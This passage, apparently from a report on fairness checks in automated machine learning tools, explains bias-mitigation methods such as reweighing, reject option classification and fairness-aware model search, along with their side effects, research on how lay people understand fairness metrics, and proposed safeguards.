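| Group B, unsuitable | 700 | 600 | 0.86 |

With these weights, the base rate is 40% in both groups. Suppose 100 applicants hold a certificate that only members of group B have, and 45 of them are suitable. Without weights, the model estimates a 45% chance of suitability and rejects them all, because the threshold is 50%. With weights, the 45 suitable people count as 60 and the 55 unsuitable people as 47. The estimate rises to 60/107, or 56%, and the model selects all 100. This corrects the interviewers' error if they marked group B too harshly, but if the records are right, the firm has selected 55 unsuitable people.

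Equal base rates in the weighted data do not guarantee equal selection rates, because the groups may still differ in the other columns. A tool can then adjust the weights and train again. Płońska and Płoński (2023), in *Fairness in Automated Machine Learning*, demonstrate this with mljar-supervised, their open-source AutoML package for Python. They used census data to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year, with sex as the protected attribute and a fairness threshold of 0.8. In 24 seconds, the package trained an ordinary model, then a weighted one, then one with adjusted weights. The last model passed with a disparate impact ratio of 0.83. Its log loss, an error measure that penalizes confident wrong predictions most, was 0.325, compared with 0.303 for the ordinary model.

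DataRobot offers reweighing too, mainly to improve demographic parity. It works only with algorithms that accept weights, which in DataRobot rules out k-nearest neighbours, naive Bayes and basic logistic regression, among others. The company sets no minimum group size but warns that the effect may be unpredictable with very few rows. Under the reweighing formula, if a table has two suitable people from a small group where 20 would be expected, each gets a weight of 10, so the model relies heavily on those two. Extra weight also can't add information that the rows lack, as the skin-lesion tests of AI agents showed.

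### Changing borderline predictions

Reject option classification keeps the trained model and changes some of its predictions. The tool defines a band around the decision threshold, where the model is least certain. Inside the band, everyone from the monitored group receives the favourable outcome and everyone from the reference group receives the unfavourable one. Predictions outside the band stay the same.

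Suppose the hiring model selects people whose probability of being suitable is above 0.5, and the band runs from 0.45 to 0.55. The band contains 60 people from group A whom the model selected and 60 from group B whom it rejected. Because their probabilities are close to 0.5, about half of them are suitable, say 32 from group A and 28 from group B. The tool reverses all 120 decisions.

| | Group A before | Group A after | Group B before | Group B after |
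|---|---|---|---|---|
| People selected | 500 | 440 | 380 | 440 |
| Suitable people selected | 400 | 368 | 240 | 268 |
| True positive rate | 80% | 74% | 80% | 89% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 14% | 20% | 25% |
| Accuracy | 80% | 79.6% | 80% | 79.6% |

The disparate impact ratio rises from 0.76 to 1.00, and accuracy falls by only 0.4 points because the model's predictions for these people were little better than guesses. But the model no longer satisfies equal opportunity, because a suitable applicant now has a 74% chance of selection in group A and an 89% chance in group B. A user who checks only the ratio and the accuracy would miss this new gap.

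DataRobot can also use this method to try to equalize true positive and true negative rates across groups. The training data must include at least two groups with 100 or more rows each.

### Which models DataRobot will change

If the user chooses a mitigation method before a full search, DataRobot applies it to the three most accurate eligible models. It copies each one, adds the mitigation step, and lists the new version on the leaderboard with a badge, so the user can compare it with the original. Users who run the quick version of the search have to start mitigation by hand.

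DataRobot can mitigate bias only in yes-or-no predictions, and only for one categorical attribute at a time. It can't mitigate the same model twice, even for a different attribute, so a user who has corrected a model for sex can't then correct it for ethnicity. A column that combines the two attributes would let the tool handle both if the groups are large enough. Models that blend several others aren't eligible, so if blends top the leaderboard, the three models chosen for mitigation come from lower down. The tool also can't mitigate bias for an attribute if more than half of its values are missing.

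### Searching for accuracy and fairness together

A tool can reward fairness while it searches for a model, rather than repairing the finished one. IBM's AutoAI does this if the user chooses "Accuracy and disparate impact" as the measure to optimise and runs the experiment again. According to IBM, the combined score equals plain accuracy when the disparate impact ratio is between 0.9 and 1.11, and is lower, possibly negative, outside that range. The default fairness check passes ratios from 0.8 to 1.25, so a pipeline with a ratio of 0.85 can pass the check but still rank lower on the leaderboard because its combined score is reduced.

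IBM's documentation adds that an open-source library, Lale, defines this score. But the library's current code, in IBM's *Source code for lale.lib.aif360.util*, follows another rule. It calculates a weighted average of accuracy and a symmetric version of the ratio, which inverts any ratio above 1:

$$\text{score} = (1-w) \times \text{accuracy} + w \times \min\left(DI,\ \frac{1}{DI}\right)$$

Here $DI$ is the disparate impact ratio and $w$ is the weight of fairness, 0.5 by default. The two rules can rank pipelines differently. For example, one pipeline might have 80% accuracy and a ratio of 0.92, and another 77% accuracy and a ratio of 1.00. Under the documented rule they score 0.80 and 0.77, so the first ranks higher, but under the rule in the code they score 0.86 and 0.885, so the second does. A user can tell which rule AutoAI applied by checking whether the combined score equals the accuracy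 for any pipeline with a ratio between 0.9 and 1.11.

The weighted average can also give a useless model a high score. If 90% of the people in the data have the favourable outcome, a model that approves everybody is 90% accurate and has a ratio of 1, for a score of 0.95. A model with 94% accuracy and a ratio of 0.90 scores 0.92. The code does protect against a model that approves nobody, because it treats the undefined ratio as zero.

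Simões and Correia anticipated a similar loophole in their AutoML experiment, where the search could choose a model that looked fair because it predicted "no" for everyone. Their performance score therefore gave equal weight to the true positive rate and the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is set to zero for a model that makes the same prediction for everyone.

### One best model or a set of trade-offs

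A weighted score is only one way to combine two goals. **Constrained search** sets a limit on unfairness and returns the most accurate model within it. **Multi-objective search** returns every model that no other model beats on both goals at once, a set that researchers call the Pareto front. The difference shows up in five invented models:

| Model | Accuracy | Disparate impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
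| 1 | 84% | 0.62 |
| 2 | 83% | 0.79 |
| 3 | 81% | 0.82 |
| 4 | 80% | 0.75 |
| 5 | 78% | 0.97 |

| How the tool chooses | What it returns |
|---|---|
| Accuracy only | Model 1 |
| Constrained search, ratio of at least 0.8 | Model 3 |
| Weighted average, 0.8 for accuracy and 0.2 for the ratio | Model 2 |
| Weighted average, 0.5 for each | Model 5 |
| Multi-objective search | Models 1, 2, 3 and 5 |

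Multi-objective search eliminates only model 4, because model 3 is both more accurate and fairer. Constrained search returns only model 3, so the user doesn't see that model 2 is two points more accurate but misses the limit by 0.01, or that model 5 treats the groups almost equally but is three points less accurate. If accuracy gets a weight of 0.8, the weighted average returns a model that fails the 0.8 check.

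No weight returns model 3, because at every weight either model 2 or model 5 scores higher. This happens when the front bends inwards. Cruz, Saleiro and colleagues (2021), in *Promoting Fairness through Hyperparameter Optimization*, still chose a weighted average for their search because the fronts in their data mostly bent outwards. When a front bends outwards, changing the weight can reach every model on it.

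Researchers disagree about which approach serves users better. Weerts and colleagues prefer the whole front, since people often revise their idea of fairness during a project. If the limit changes, a user with the front can pick another model, while constrained search may have to start again. In their page *Fairness*, the AutoML.org research groups agree that only someone who knows the field can judge the trade-off. Perrone, Donini and colleagues (2020) argue in *Fair Bayesian Optimization* that a fixed limit suits cases where a law or policy sets the acceptable level, though their example, the four-fifths rule, is not a legal limit. A fixed limit also saves time, because the search doesn't explore models that nobody would be allowed to use.

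The front gives a non-expert a truer picture but is harder to use, since the user has to make the decision that the tool was supposed to simplify. Esri's ArcGIS software offers a reasonable compromise. It picks the model with the lowest log loss among those that meet the fairness threshold, and its report plots the models' accuracy against their fairness, with the acceptable range in green. If no model meets the threshold, ArcGIS still saves the one with the lowest log loss and mentions this in the report. A user who starts making predictions without opening the report would not know that the model had missed the threshold.

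### What the tuning experiments found

Most of these methods come from experiments on tuning, the search for good settings. Perrone and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, built a constrained search called FairBO. After each trial, it estimates two things for the settings it has not tried yet: how much they would improve accuracy, and how likely they are to stay within the limit. It multiplies the two and tries the settings with the highest product:

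$$\text{EI}(\lambda) \times P\left(c(\lambda) \le \epsilon\right)$$

In this formula, $\lambda$ is a choice of settings, $\text{EI}$ is the expected improvement, $c$ is the gap between the groups and $\epsilon$ is the limit. Settings with an expected gain of 2 points and a 30% chance of meeting the limit score 0.6. Settings with an expected gain of 1 point and a 90% chance score 0.9, so FairBO tries those first. Until it has found one model within the limit, it ranks settings only by their chance of meeting the limit.

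The researchers tested FairBO on census incomes, German credit records and COMPAS, the data on reoffending. On the census data, FairBO found its best random forest (a model made of many decision trees) five times faster than a random search did, with the gap in selection rates limited to 5 percentage points. A search for accuracy alone could get stuck among accurate models that all exceeded the limit. In another test, they compared methods for simple linear models, with a limit of 10 points. The table shows the error rates of the best models within the limit.

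| Method | Census | German credit | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness built into the training of a linear model (FERM) | 16.4% | 18.5% | 28.5% |
| FairBO, which changes only the settings | 17.5% | 19.6% | 30.7% |
| Rebalancing the data (SMOTE) | 17.8% | 20.6% | 32.1% |
| Adversarial debiasing | 23.7% | 22.7% | 32.7% |

FairBO came within about two points of the specialised method and works with any type of model. Adversarial debiasing trains a model to predict well while hiding the protected attribute from a second model. Its 23.7% error on the census data equals that of a model that predicts a low income for everyone, so it may have met the limit by learning nothing useful. FairBO carries the same risk because its most influential settings control regularisation, and a model that is regularised strongly enough ignores its inputs and treats everybody alike. The error rates are also probably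 too low, because they come from the validation data that the search used to choose its models.

Cruz and colleagues, most of them at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, worked on the practical problem of spotting fraudulent applications for bank accounts. A false positive means an honest person is refused an account, so they compared false positive rates across age groups. Their method, Fairband, tries 81 settings in its largest round, giving each about 1% of the full training budget. It keeps the best third by a weighted average of performance and fairness, triples the budget for each, and repeats until one remains. This saves time if models that balance performance and fairness well early on still do so after full training.

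On the fraud data, fairness-aware tuning found models that were 111% fairer than those from ordinary tuning but had 6% lower recall, the share of fraudulent applications that a model catches. Both figures are relative, so a 111% increase would raise a ratio of 0.30 to 0.63, still below the 0.8 needed to pass.

Wu and Wang added bias mitigation to FLAML, one of the code libraries that Narayanan audited. According to Weerts and colleagues, the program chooses during the search whether to try new pipelines or reduce bias in a promising one. To reduce bias, it uses exponentiated gradient, a technique that trains a model repeatedly with different penalties for gaps between groups and combines the results. The technique supports only some fairness metrics.

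Nguyen, Biswas and Rajan (2023), in *Fix Fairness, Don't Ruin Accuracy*, extended another AutoML library, Auto-Sklearn. Their program, Fair-AutoML, takes an unfair model and looks for better settings. It tries to minimise this cost, where $f$ is the gap between groups and $a$ is accuracy:

$$\beta f + (1-\beta)(1-a)$$

The program sets $\beta$ itself. It starts with the value at which the original model has the same loss as a model that always predicts the more common outcome. Suppose the original is 85% accurate with a gap of 0.18, and the other is 76% accurate with no gap. The starting value is then 0.09/(0.09 + 0.18), or one third, and both models have a loss of 0.16. A new model must have a lower loss than that. Each time one does, the program raises $\beta$ by 0.05, which puts more weight on fairness.

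Fair-AutoML was tested on 16 models from the data-science site Kaggle, covering four datasets. Each model was measured with four fairness metrics, for a total of 64 cases. A case counted as repaired only if the method did better than a crude alternative that replaces a random share of the model's predictions with a single answer, which reduces bias but also lowers accuracy. Fair-AutoML repaired 60 cases. The best existing method repaired 44, reweighing 35, unmodified Auto-Sklearn 28 and reject option classification 23.

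The figure of 60 is generous, because Fair-AutoML had four versions, one for each metric, and the detailed results show that a case counted as repaired if any version succeeded. Each version alone repaired between 52 and 59 cases, still far more than the other methods.

The success of reweighing also depended on the metric. It repaired the disparate impact ratio in 14 of the 16 models, but repaired the gap in true positive rates in only 5. In 8 models, it both widened that gap and lowered accuracy.

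### What mitigation costs in accuracy

DataRobot tells users to expect a small loss of accuracy in exchange for greater fairness, although in its own example the mitigated model is both more accurate and fairer than the original. Nguyen and colleagues tested the two methods DataRobot offers, using versions from an open-source toolkit, so their detailed results allow a rough test of that advice. For each dataset, the table gives the range of changes in accuracy across the four models, in percentage points.

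| Dataset | Fair-AutoML, all versions | Reweighing | Reject option classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | +1.0 to −5.2 | +0.9 to −5.6 | −4.7 to −6.1 |
| Bank marketing | +1.4 to −2.3 | +0.1 to −0.8 | −1.8 to −14.3 |
| German credit | +1.0 to −2.7 | +0.5 to −2.8 | −20.3 to −44.6 |
| Titanic survival | 0.0 to −13.6 | −12.9 to −16.6 | −15.2 to −17.8 |

Reweighing lowered predictive performance by under 3 points on the bank and credit data, but by much more on the Titanic data. Women on the Titanic survived far more often than men, so a model can predict survival equally often for both only by making many mistakes. Reject option classification lowered performance the most, with losses of over 40 points on the credit data, which would make a model worthless. In the worked example, the loss was 0.4 points because the band was narrow. A wide band reverses decisions about people whose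 outcome the model could predict well.

The search by Simões and Correia, in April 2026, lost 9.4% of predictive performance on average, more than the 6% that Cruz and colleagues report. The two percentages are not comparable, because Simões and Correia set themselves a harder task. Their fairness score averaged three metrics, and they calculated each as the gap between the best-treated and worst-treated combinations of attributes such as age, race and sex. Cruz and colleagues measured only one gap, for one attribute at a time.

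On this evidence, mitigation often reduces accuracy only slightly when groups have similar base rates, but much more when their base rates are far apart. Users can't infer their own loss of accuracy from a published average, so they have to measure it on their own data.

### Why a few standard datasets prove little

Perrone and colleagues, Nguyen and colleagues, Simões and Correia, and Płońska and Płoński all use the census data. Weerts and colleagues warn that methods developed on a few datasets may suit few others. Results do vary widely between datasets. In the test by Nguyen and colleagues, a method that changes predictions to equalise error rates repaired all 16 census cases but none of the 16 bank marketing cases.

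Researchers also tend to choose datasets because they are available. Predicting who survived the Titanic doesn't inform any real decision, and a better score on COMPAS records doesn't show what would happen to defendants if a court used the model. Weerts and colleagues say they cannot endorse using the existing benchmarks to claim progress in fairness.

Some of the groups being compared are tiny. The German credit dataset has only 1,000 rows in total, and the Titanic dataset has 891. In the census data used by Simões and Correia, the smallest group makes up 0.1% of the records, or about 50 people, so each test set contains around ten of them. The measured gap between the best-treated and worst-treated groups can then depend on one or two predictions.

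The fraud data are closer to real use, but they cover only one kind of decision. The experiments show what such mitigation methods can do, but none tested the mitigation built into DataRobot or AutoAI, so customers of those products may get different results.

### Side effects that a better score can hide

A tool can reach parity by treating the better-off group worse. Suppose a bank approves 80% of creditworthy men and 60% of creditworthy women. If the tool lowers the men's rate to 60%, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's rises from 0.75 to 1.00, but no additional woman gets a loan and a quarter of the creditworthy men who would have been approved are refused. Raising the women's rate to 80% would also give a ratio of 1.00, because parity metrics compare the two rates and set no minimum for either.

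An improvement can also disappear when the model is used on new people, because a search tries many models and may keep one that passed by luck. With 1,000 people in each group, a model with a true ratio of 0.76 has about a 16% chance of scoring above 0.8. If a search tried ten such models and their scores varied independently, the chance that at least one would pass would be about 82%. Scores on the same rows tend to move together, so the real chance is lower, but every extra trial increases it. Weerts and colleagues note that models within a limit on validation data may exceed it on test data or in use. A stricter limit during the search, such as 0.85, leaves some margin.

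Some methods make decisions partly at random. To equalise error rates exactly, a tool may approve a borderline applicant with a probability of, say, 30%. Exponentiated gradient may instead pick one of its several models at random for each prediction. The rates are then equal on average, but as Perrone and colleagues point out, the same model could accept an applicant for a loan at one time and refuse that person at another. Such a refusal would be hard to explain to the applicant.

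A gain for one group can also hide a loss for another. In this example, 100 people of each kind apply, and the tool mitigates for sex only:

| | Selected before | Selected after |
|---|---|---|
| Men, ethnicity X | 60 | 60 |
| Men, ethnicity Y | 50 | 35 |
| Women, ethnicity X | 45 | 60 |
| Women, ethnicity Y | 35 | 35 |
| Ratio of women's rate to men's | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Ratio of ethnicity Y's rate to X's | 0.81 | 0.58 |

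The total stays at 190, and the check on sex changes from a fail to a perfect pass. But all 15 additional women belong to ethnicity X, and they replace 15 men of ethnicity Y. The model used to pass the check on ethnicity and now fails it badly. This is easy to miss because DataRobot is limited to one attribute at a time.

The last problem is that reject option classification has to know each new applicant's group, and it can give different answers to two people with the same predicted probability because their groups differ. Perrone and colleagues warn that this may invite legal challenges. The US Civil Rights Act of 1991, for example, forbids employers to use different cut-off scores for employment tests according to race or sex. Cruz and colleagues also object on practical grounds, because a company would have to ask every customer which group they belong to.

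Reweighing uses the group only in training, so the trained model doesn't use it to make predictions unless the attribute is also an input. The example code from Płońska and Płoński passes sex to the tool along with the other columns, so a user who copies it should remove sex from the inputs if the law forbids using it.

These side effects are easy to overlook, but most checks for them require only the original model, the changed model and a table of test cases.

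| Side effect | What the user may notice | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| The better-off group is treated worse | The ratio improves while the total number of favourable outcomes falls | Each group's own rates before and after |
| The gain vanishes on new data | The score is only just above the limit, then drops after release | The same metric on rows that the search never used |
| Decisions depend on chance | The same application gets a different answer | Two runs of the same file, with the rows in a different order |
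| Another group loses | Often nothing, because the chosen metric passes | Every protected attribute and combination, before and after |
| Group membership alters a decision | The finished model asks for sex or ethnicity | Whether the answer changes when only that value changes |

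## How people without statistical training handle these choices

Those checks help only if someone thinks to run them and understands the results. Researchers have tested how well lay people understand fairness metrics and which ones they would choose, and studied how machine learning practitioners work with fairness software. None of the studies described here involved observing non-experts as they used an AutoML product's fairness check, so conclusions about those users are inferences from people in similar situations.

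### How well lay people understand the metrics

*Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics* (Saha, Schumann and colleagues, 2020) reports two online surveys of adults whose education and ethnicity roughly matched the US census. The first, in August 2019, described demographic parity to 147 people as a rule for a decision-maker, without formulas. In the hiring version, the rule was that if women make up 40% of applicants, they should receive 40% of the offers.

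Participants then answered nine questions. One asked whether the rule always lets a manager make offers only to the most qualified applicants. It doesn't, because if the firm in the hiring example had 800 places, it could fill them with the 500 suitable people from group A and the 300 from group B, but the rule would require 400 from each group. The average score was 6.2 out of 9. Seven of the questions had only two possible answers, so someone who guessed would get about 3.5 points from those alone.

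Many participants did not apply the rule they had read. Of the 146 who described how they answered, 57 relied partly or wholly on their own idea of fairness. Those 57 averaged fewer than 5 points, compared with 7.1 for those who used only the rule. An AutoML user could make the same mistake by reading "fair" on a report in the everyday sense, when it means only that two selection rates are close.

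The second survey, in early 2020, had 349 participants and covered only hiring. Each person saw one of four rules, chosen at random and explained with pictures. The average score was 53%. People with at least a bachelor's degree scored about 14 percentage points higher than people who had not finished high school, after allowing for which rule they saw.

The hardest rule required equal false negative rates, meaning that the employer rejects the same share of qualified people in each group. Participants scored about 11 points lower on it than on demographic parity. This rule is equivalent to equal opportunity, because rejecting 20% of qualified applicants is the same as selecting 80% of them. Several participants said they did not understand why an employer would reject qualified people at all. A tool might therefore explain the metric better by describing the qualified people the employer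 selects, though the survey did not test that wording. The comparison between rules is also uncertain, because the researchers dropped questions that did not fit with the rest, leaving four for this rule and seven or eight for each of the others.

In the first survey, people who felt confident that they could apply the rule tended to score higher. In the second, confidence had no relation to the score, although the typical participant said they were confident. Help that users have to request may therefore miss people who have misunderstood a metric without realizing it. DataRobot's questionnaire, for example, is for people who are unsure which metric to choose.

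People who understood less also objected less. In the first survey, those who disagreed with the rule averaged 7.0 points for comprehension, and those who agreed with it averaged 5.5. The second survey found the same pattern, but the correlation was very weak (0.11). An organisation that explains its metric to staff or applicants and hears no complaints can't assume that they understood and approved of it. Both surveys predate AI chatbots. Users can now ask a chatbot for an explanation, which may help them understand better or may only make them more confident.

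### Which metrics lay people choose

In *EARN Fairness*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2024) gave participants much more help. They recruited 18 people aged 18 to 47 with no background in AI and asked them to judge a model that rated people's credit. Each participant watched a video tutorial and spent an hour with a researcher and an interactive program, which explained eight metrics using 1,000 German credit records. Participants then ranked their three favourite metrics.

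| Metric | What it requires | Participants who ranked it first |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional statistical parity | Equal selection rates among people who are alike in a relevant way, such as having the same kind of job | 7 |
| Counterfactual fairness | The same result for a person if only their sex, age or other protected attribute were different | 6 |
| Consistency | Similar results for similar people | 5 |
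| Equal opportunity | Equal true positive rates | 1 |
| Equalized odds | Equal true and false positive rates | 1 |
| Demographic parity | Equal selection rates | 0 |
| Equal false positive rates | The half of equalized odds that concerns people with bad credit | 0 |
| Predictive parity | Equal precision | 0 |

The numbers add up to 20 because two people each ranked two metrics joint first. Only two participants had demographic parity in their top three, and both put it third. Yet AutoAI's only metric is a version of demographic parity, and neither AutoAI nor ArcGIS offers any of the three most popular metrics for its check.

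The participants' reasons were mostly sensible. Those who liked conditional statistical parity wanted to compare people with similar jobs or savings. Without any training, one participant recognised the problem of proxy variables, objecting that age affects credit history and employment, so comparing people with the same credit history could hide unfairness to a younger group.

Supporters of counterfactual fairness liked changing only a person's sex or age and seeing whether the prediction changes. They may have missed that this test, like IBM's perturbation method, cannot detect bias that works through proxy variables. One participant did notice that changing the attribute had almost no effect, while the differences between age groups were visible. People need to know about this limitation before choosing the metric.

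The participants also set limits on how far groups could differ. For comparisons on a single attribute, such as sex, the average limit was 9 percentage points, and answers ranged from 0 to 30. Only one person would have accepted the 25 points that ArcGIS counts as fair. The hiring model's gap of 12 points would have been too large for 14 of the 18. They were thinking about credit, not hiring, but their answers show how far a software default can be from what the people affected would accept.

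The researchers then formed three teams and asked each to agree on a metric. The first used majority votes, the second insisted on unanimity and reached a deadlock, and the third held a debate that a few members dominated. Each team ended up combining metrics: two put conditional statistical parity first, with individual comparisons as a backup, and the other chose the reverse order. Two members of the first team disagreed about fairness in a way that more statistical training would not have settled. One thought it unfair that two people with the same credit score could get different answers because of their groups. The other replied that looking only at individuals ignores inequality between groups in society.

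Eight participants found the program mentally demanding, and one called comparing metrics "mind-twisting". They had a tutorial, a researcher in the room and an hour to think, whereas an AutoML user may have only a menu and a few sentences of explanation. The sample was small and fairly young, so the ranking is weak evidence of what the public wants. The variety of answers is more informative and matches the earlier finding that few people choose the same metric for every feature.

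### What trained practitioners find difficult

Most research on fairness software involves people who build models for a living. *Towards Fairness in Practice* (2021) develops criteria for judging fairness toolkits from the feedback of 20 machine learning practitioners, who used such toolkits to make important decisions in a simulated scenario. In *The Landscape and Gaps in Open Source Fairness Toolkits*, Lee and Singh (2021) compared toolkits with what practitioners needed and found that the toolkits were hard to integrate with other software and had inadequate documentation and support. Weerts and colleagues add that practitioners often do not know how to fit a toolkit into their work.

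These studies describe software from around 2021, so their criticisms of particular features may be out of date. A point-and-click product also removes some of the difficulties, such as connecting one library to another, but users still have to interpret the metrics.

Practitioners can also trust software too much. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestion even when other information contradicts it. Weerts and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Kaur and colleagues of tools that explain a model's predictions. Practitioners sometimes accepted the explanations at face value when they should have used them as a starting point for questions. The study did not cover fairness scores, but they also give a simple summary of a complicated model.

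The evidence about non-experts in AutoML is less direct. In the 2023 audit of four products, Narayanan argues that non-experts may be especially vulnerable because they may lack the expertise to find or fix a fairness problem. That is plausible, but the audit examined the products' features and did not test users. Narayanan worked through each tool as a non-expert might for the 2025 thesis, and concluded that many interfaces reinforce automation bias. A researcher who knows what to look for can find a missing warning this way, but cannot measure how often real users would be misled.

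Detjen and colleagues ran the closest experiment with beginners, but it tested how well participants planned experiments, not how they chose or read a fairness metric. Weerts and colleagues write that knowledge of how people interact with AutoML systems is limited. The risks below are therefore inferred from how the tools work and how people behave in related studies, and nobody yet knows how common they are.

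### Defaults and reassuring labels

Because DataRobot, AutoAI and Clarify don't check for bias by default, a user who keeps the default settings gets a model without a fairness score. Users who turn the check on may accept its default threshold just as readily.

Users can then think that passing a check proves more than it does. Esri promises in its ArcGIS documentation that its methods ensure a model that "does not exhibit bias" or discrimination against protected groups. On the same page, it calls the ranges that count as fair "somewhat arbitrary", which undermines the promise, but a user who reads only the introduction will miss this. No metric in the tool could support the promise, because each measures only one kind of gap between the groups that the user has named. H2O similarly suggests in its tutorial that dropping certain columns produces a model free of bias.

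Esri also gives advice that could lead users to skip a check they need. It says users can look at how much each sensitive attribute contributes to the model's predictions and leave those that contribute little out of the fairness evaluation. But as the career-break example showed, a model that does not use sex can still select far fewer women, and a user who followed Esri's advice would have no reason to check for that gap.

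Weerts and colleagues warn that users of an AutoML tool with fairness features may expect it to optimise for the right goal almost automatically, and may examine its model less carefully than one they had built by hand. They may also fail to notice a column that reveals the answer or a group that is missing, because the tool doesn't force them to look at the data as building a model by hand would. Pressure from managers to start using a model quickly can make both problems worse.

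### Choosing the check that passes

A user whose model fails a fairness check can try another metric or divide people into different groups. *Fairness Hacking* (Meding and Hagendorff, 2023) describes how someone could do this deliberately to hide bias. It compares the practice to p-hacking, in which a scientist tries many analyses and reports only the one that gives a statistically significant result.

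In one version, the metric stays the same but the groups being compared change. The researchers simulated 100 people with 1,000 random yes-or-no attributes and a model that was not biased on any of them. Some attributes still showed large gaps by chance. A test at the usual 5% level would flag about 50 of the 1,000, so someone could claim that a fair model is biased, or pick an attribute with no gap and present the model as fair.

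The result can also depend on the metric, even when the groups stay the same. Using American survey data, researchers trained a model to predict patients' use of health care and compared Black and white patients with 12 metrics. Eight metrics showed bias against Black patients and four showed bias against white patients. In a simulation, the researchers made a model 70 percentage points less accurate for one group than for the other. Three of the 12 metrics, including the comparison of selection rates, still showed no bias.

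Users can do the same without meaning to deceive anyone. Someone who checks the hiring model in ArcGIS might start with the demographic parity ratio, see it fail, assume they picked the wrong option, and try the demographic parity difference, which passes. They may believe they have corrected a mistake. If they save only the final report, nobody else will know about the first result.

Meding and Hagendorff recommend publishing a confidence interval with each score and widening it when the analyst tests many attributes. The table shows how this affects the gaps between racial groups in the health-care data. A negative number means the gap could run in the other direction.

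| What the metric compares | Measured gap | 95% interval for one attribute | Interval adjusted for 134 attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 12.1 points | 0.3 to 23.8 | −9.3 to 33.4 |
| Error rate | 6.4 points | 2.7 to 10.1 | −0.4 to 13.1 |
| Selection rate | 8.4 points | 5.0 to 11.8 | 2.2 to 14.6 |

Without the adjustment, all three gaps are statistically significant. With it, only the gap in selection rates is, because the other two intervals include zero. (The paper's text names the error rate as the gap that stays significant, but its own numbers do not support that.)

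The adjustment protects against false alarms, but a company, unlike a scientist, usually wants to find no significant gap. It could get that result by testing race alongside 133 irrelevant attributes. A wide interval also does not show that a model is fair, since the interval for true positive rates includes a gap of 33 points. The adjustment is safe only if someone decides which groups to compare before calculating any scores.

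### Who should make the choice

Weerts and colleagues conclude that "fairness cannot be automated", but they still want AutoML tools to include fairness features. They argue that much of the work is technical and repetitive. A tool can test many models against several metrics, split the data properly and avoid programming mistakes, which leaves users more time to choose the data, the groups and the metric. A faster search also lets users see the consequences of one definition of fairness and try another.

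The argument's weak point is its assumption about what people do with the time they save. An employer could use that time to interview rejected applicants, or to build more models. Weerts and colleagues recognise this risk, and add that users still need basic data science skills to frame the problem and monitor the result. The argument therefore has a gap for non-experts working alone, because the tool does technical work that they could not have done anyway, and they must still make judgements that they may not know they are making.

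Researchers also disagree about whose judgement should count. The AutoML research groups that publish the page *Fairness* want to put experts in charge who know which concepts of fairness they care about. Luo and colleagues object to leaving metrics to AI experts, because fairness is a social value that people interpret differently. Specialists differ too. In research on lending that Luo and colleagues cite, data scientists preferred to compare groups, while people who worked in lending focused mainly on individuals. On this view, the people who live with the decision have a better claim than statisticians to judge whether it is worse to refuse a good borrower or to approve one who will default.

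Both sides have a point, because most steps of a fairness check combine a technical question with a question of values.

| Step | Question for statistics | Question of values |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the groups | Does each group have enough people for a reliable score? | Which groups need protection? |
| Choosing the metric | Which metrics conflict on this data, and what can each one miss? | Which kind of error does more harm? |
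| Setting the limit | How much would the score vary by chance? | How large a gap is acceptable? |
| Reducing the bias | What does each group gain or lose? | Is the exchange worth it? |

The answers in one column often depend on those in the other. Two of Luo's participants would not accept any difference between groups. Suppose a model selects 50% of each of two groups in the long run, and the check covers 100 people from each. The measured rates would be equal only about 6% of the time, so a limit of zero would reject almost every fair model. Even a rule that rejected only gaps of 10 points or more would reject this model about 18% of the time. A statistician can explain this and suggest testing more people, but should not quietly replace the participants' limit with a looser one.

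Answering some questions, such as whether interviewers rated group B unfairly, requires neither statistics nor a view about values. The recruiters or applicants may know the answer when the person using the software does not.

### How well the proposed remedies work

Questionnaires turn a technical menu into questions about harm and errors, which suits people who know their field but not the statistics. No study described here tested whether non-experts choose better metrics with DataRobot's questionnaire than without it. The surveys by Saha and colleagues suggest that a plain-language explanation leaves many people confused, even with pictures. To catch some of the misunderstandings that users do not know they have, a questionnaire could include a short test, such as asking whether the chosen metric allows a model to overlook most of the suitable people in one group.

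**Deliberate friction** means slowing users down at important points, for example by making them write a reason before they accept a metric. Weerts and colleagues recommend it to counter automation bias, but they take the idea from research on interface design and do not test it in an AutoML tool. Users may learn to give a reason without choosing any better. Detjen and colleagues gave beginners written guidance, but it helped with overall plans more clearly than with specific choices, so their results give only limited reason to hope that friction would improve those choices.

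Warnings are most promising for statistical problems, because software can detect those without knowing what the user values. Weerts and colleagues want tools to warn users when a group is too small to support a conclusion. According to Meding and Hagendorff, none of the standard fairness packages calculated confidence intervals by default in 2023, so doing that would have been an obvious improvement. Narayanan found that only a few of the audited tools gave visible alerts or explanations about fairness. These findings don't show whether users would act on warnings. Since "sample too small" means little to someone who has never studied sampling, a warning also needs to tell the user what to do next, such as testing more people or reading the individual cases.

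**Review by affected people** has more direct evidence, although it comes mainly from an 18-person study by Luo and colleagues. Given time and explanations, people without statistical training could give reasons for their preferences and agree on a compromise. The study did not test whether the compromise led to better credit decisions. Such a compromise would also be hard to enter into a product such as AutoAI, which has no option for using one choice first and another if somebody complains.

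The researchers suggest a points system for groups that cannot agree, with three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third. Conditional statistical parity would have won with 36 points, ahead of consistency with 23. But they are wary of using more arithmetic to settle a social disagreement. An organisation would also have to decide whom to invite. With a hiring model, for example, current employees are easy to reach, but the people it harms most are rejected applicants.

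**Sign-off by a trained reviewer** is meant to catch problems that lay people cannot be expected to notice, such as leakage or a misleading denominator. A reviewer would probably have caught the job-offer model that rejected every applicant. None of the studies compared projects with and without such a reviewer, and trained people also make mistakes. The practitioners in Kaur's study trusted explanations too readily, and even Luo and colleagues wrongly describe 0.8 as a fairness threshold set by US law. A reviewer also needs the authority to stop a model, or managers who want to use it quickly can ignore the advice.

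The simplest safeguard against choosing a favourable check is to write down the metric, the groups and the limit in advance. Dataiku's tutorial asks users to do this for the metric. Meding and Hagendorff borrow the idea from science, where researchers register their plans before collecting data. They do not test it on fairness checks, and a written plan can still contain a bad metric. But writing a plan takes almost no effort, requires no statistical training, and lets a colleague see whether the published result comes from the planned check. AutoML tools could help by recording every metric and grouping the user tried, including the ones that failed.
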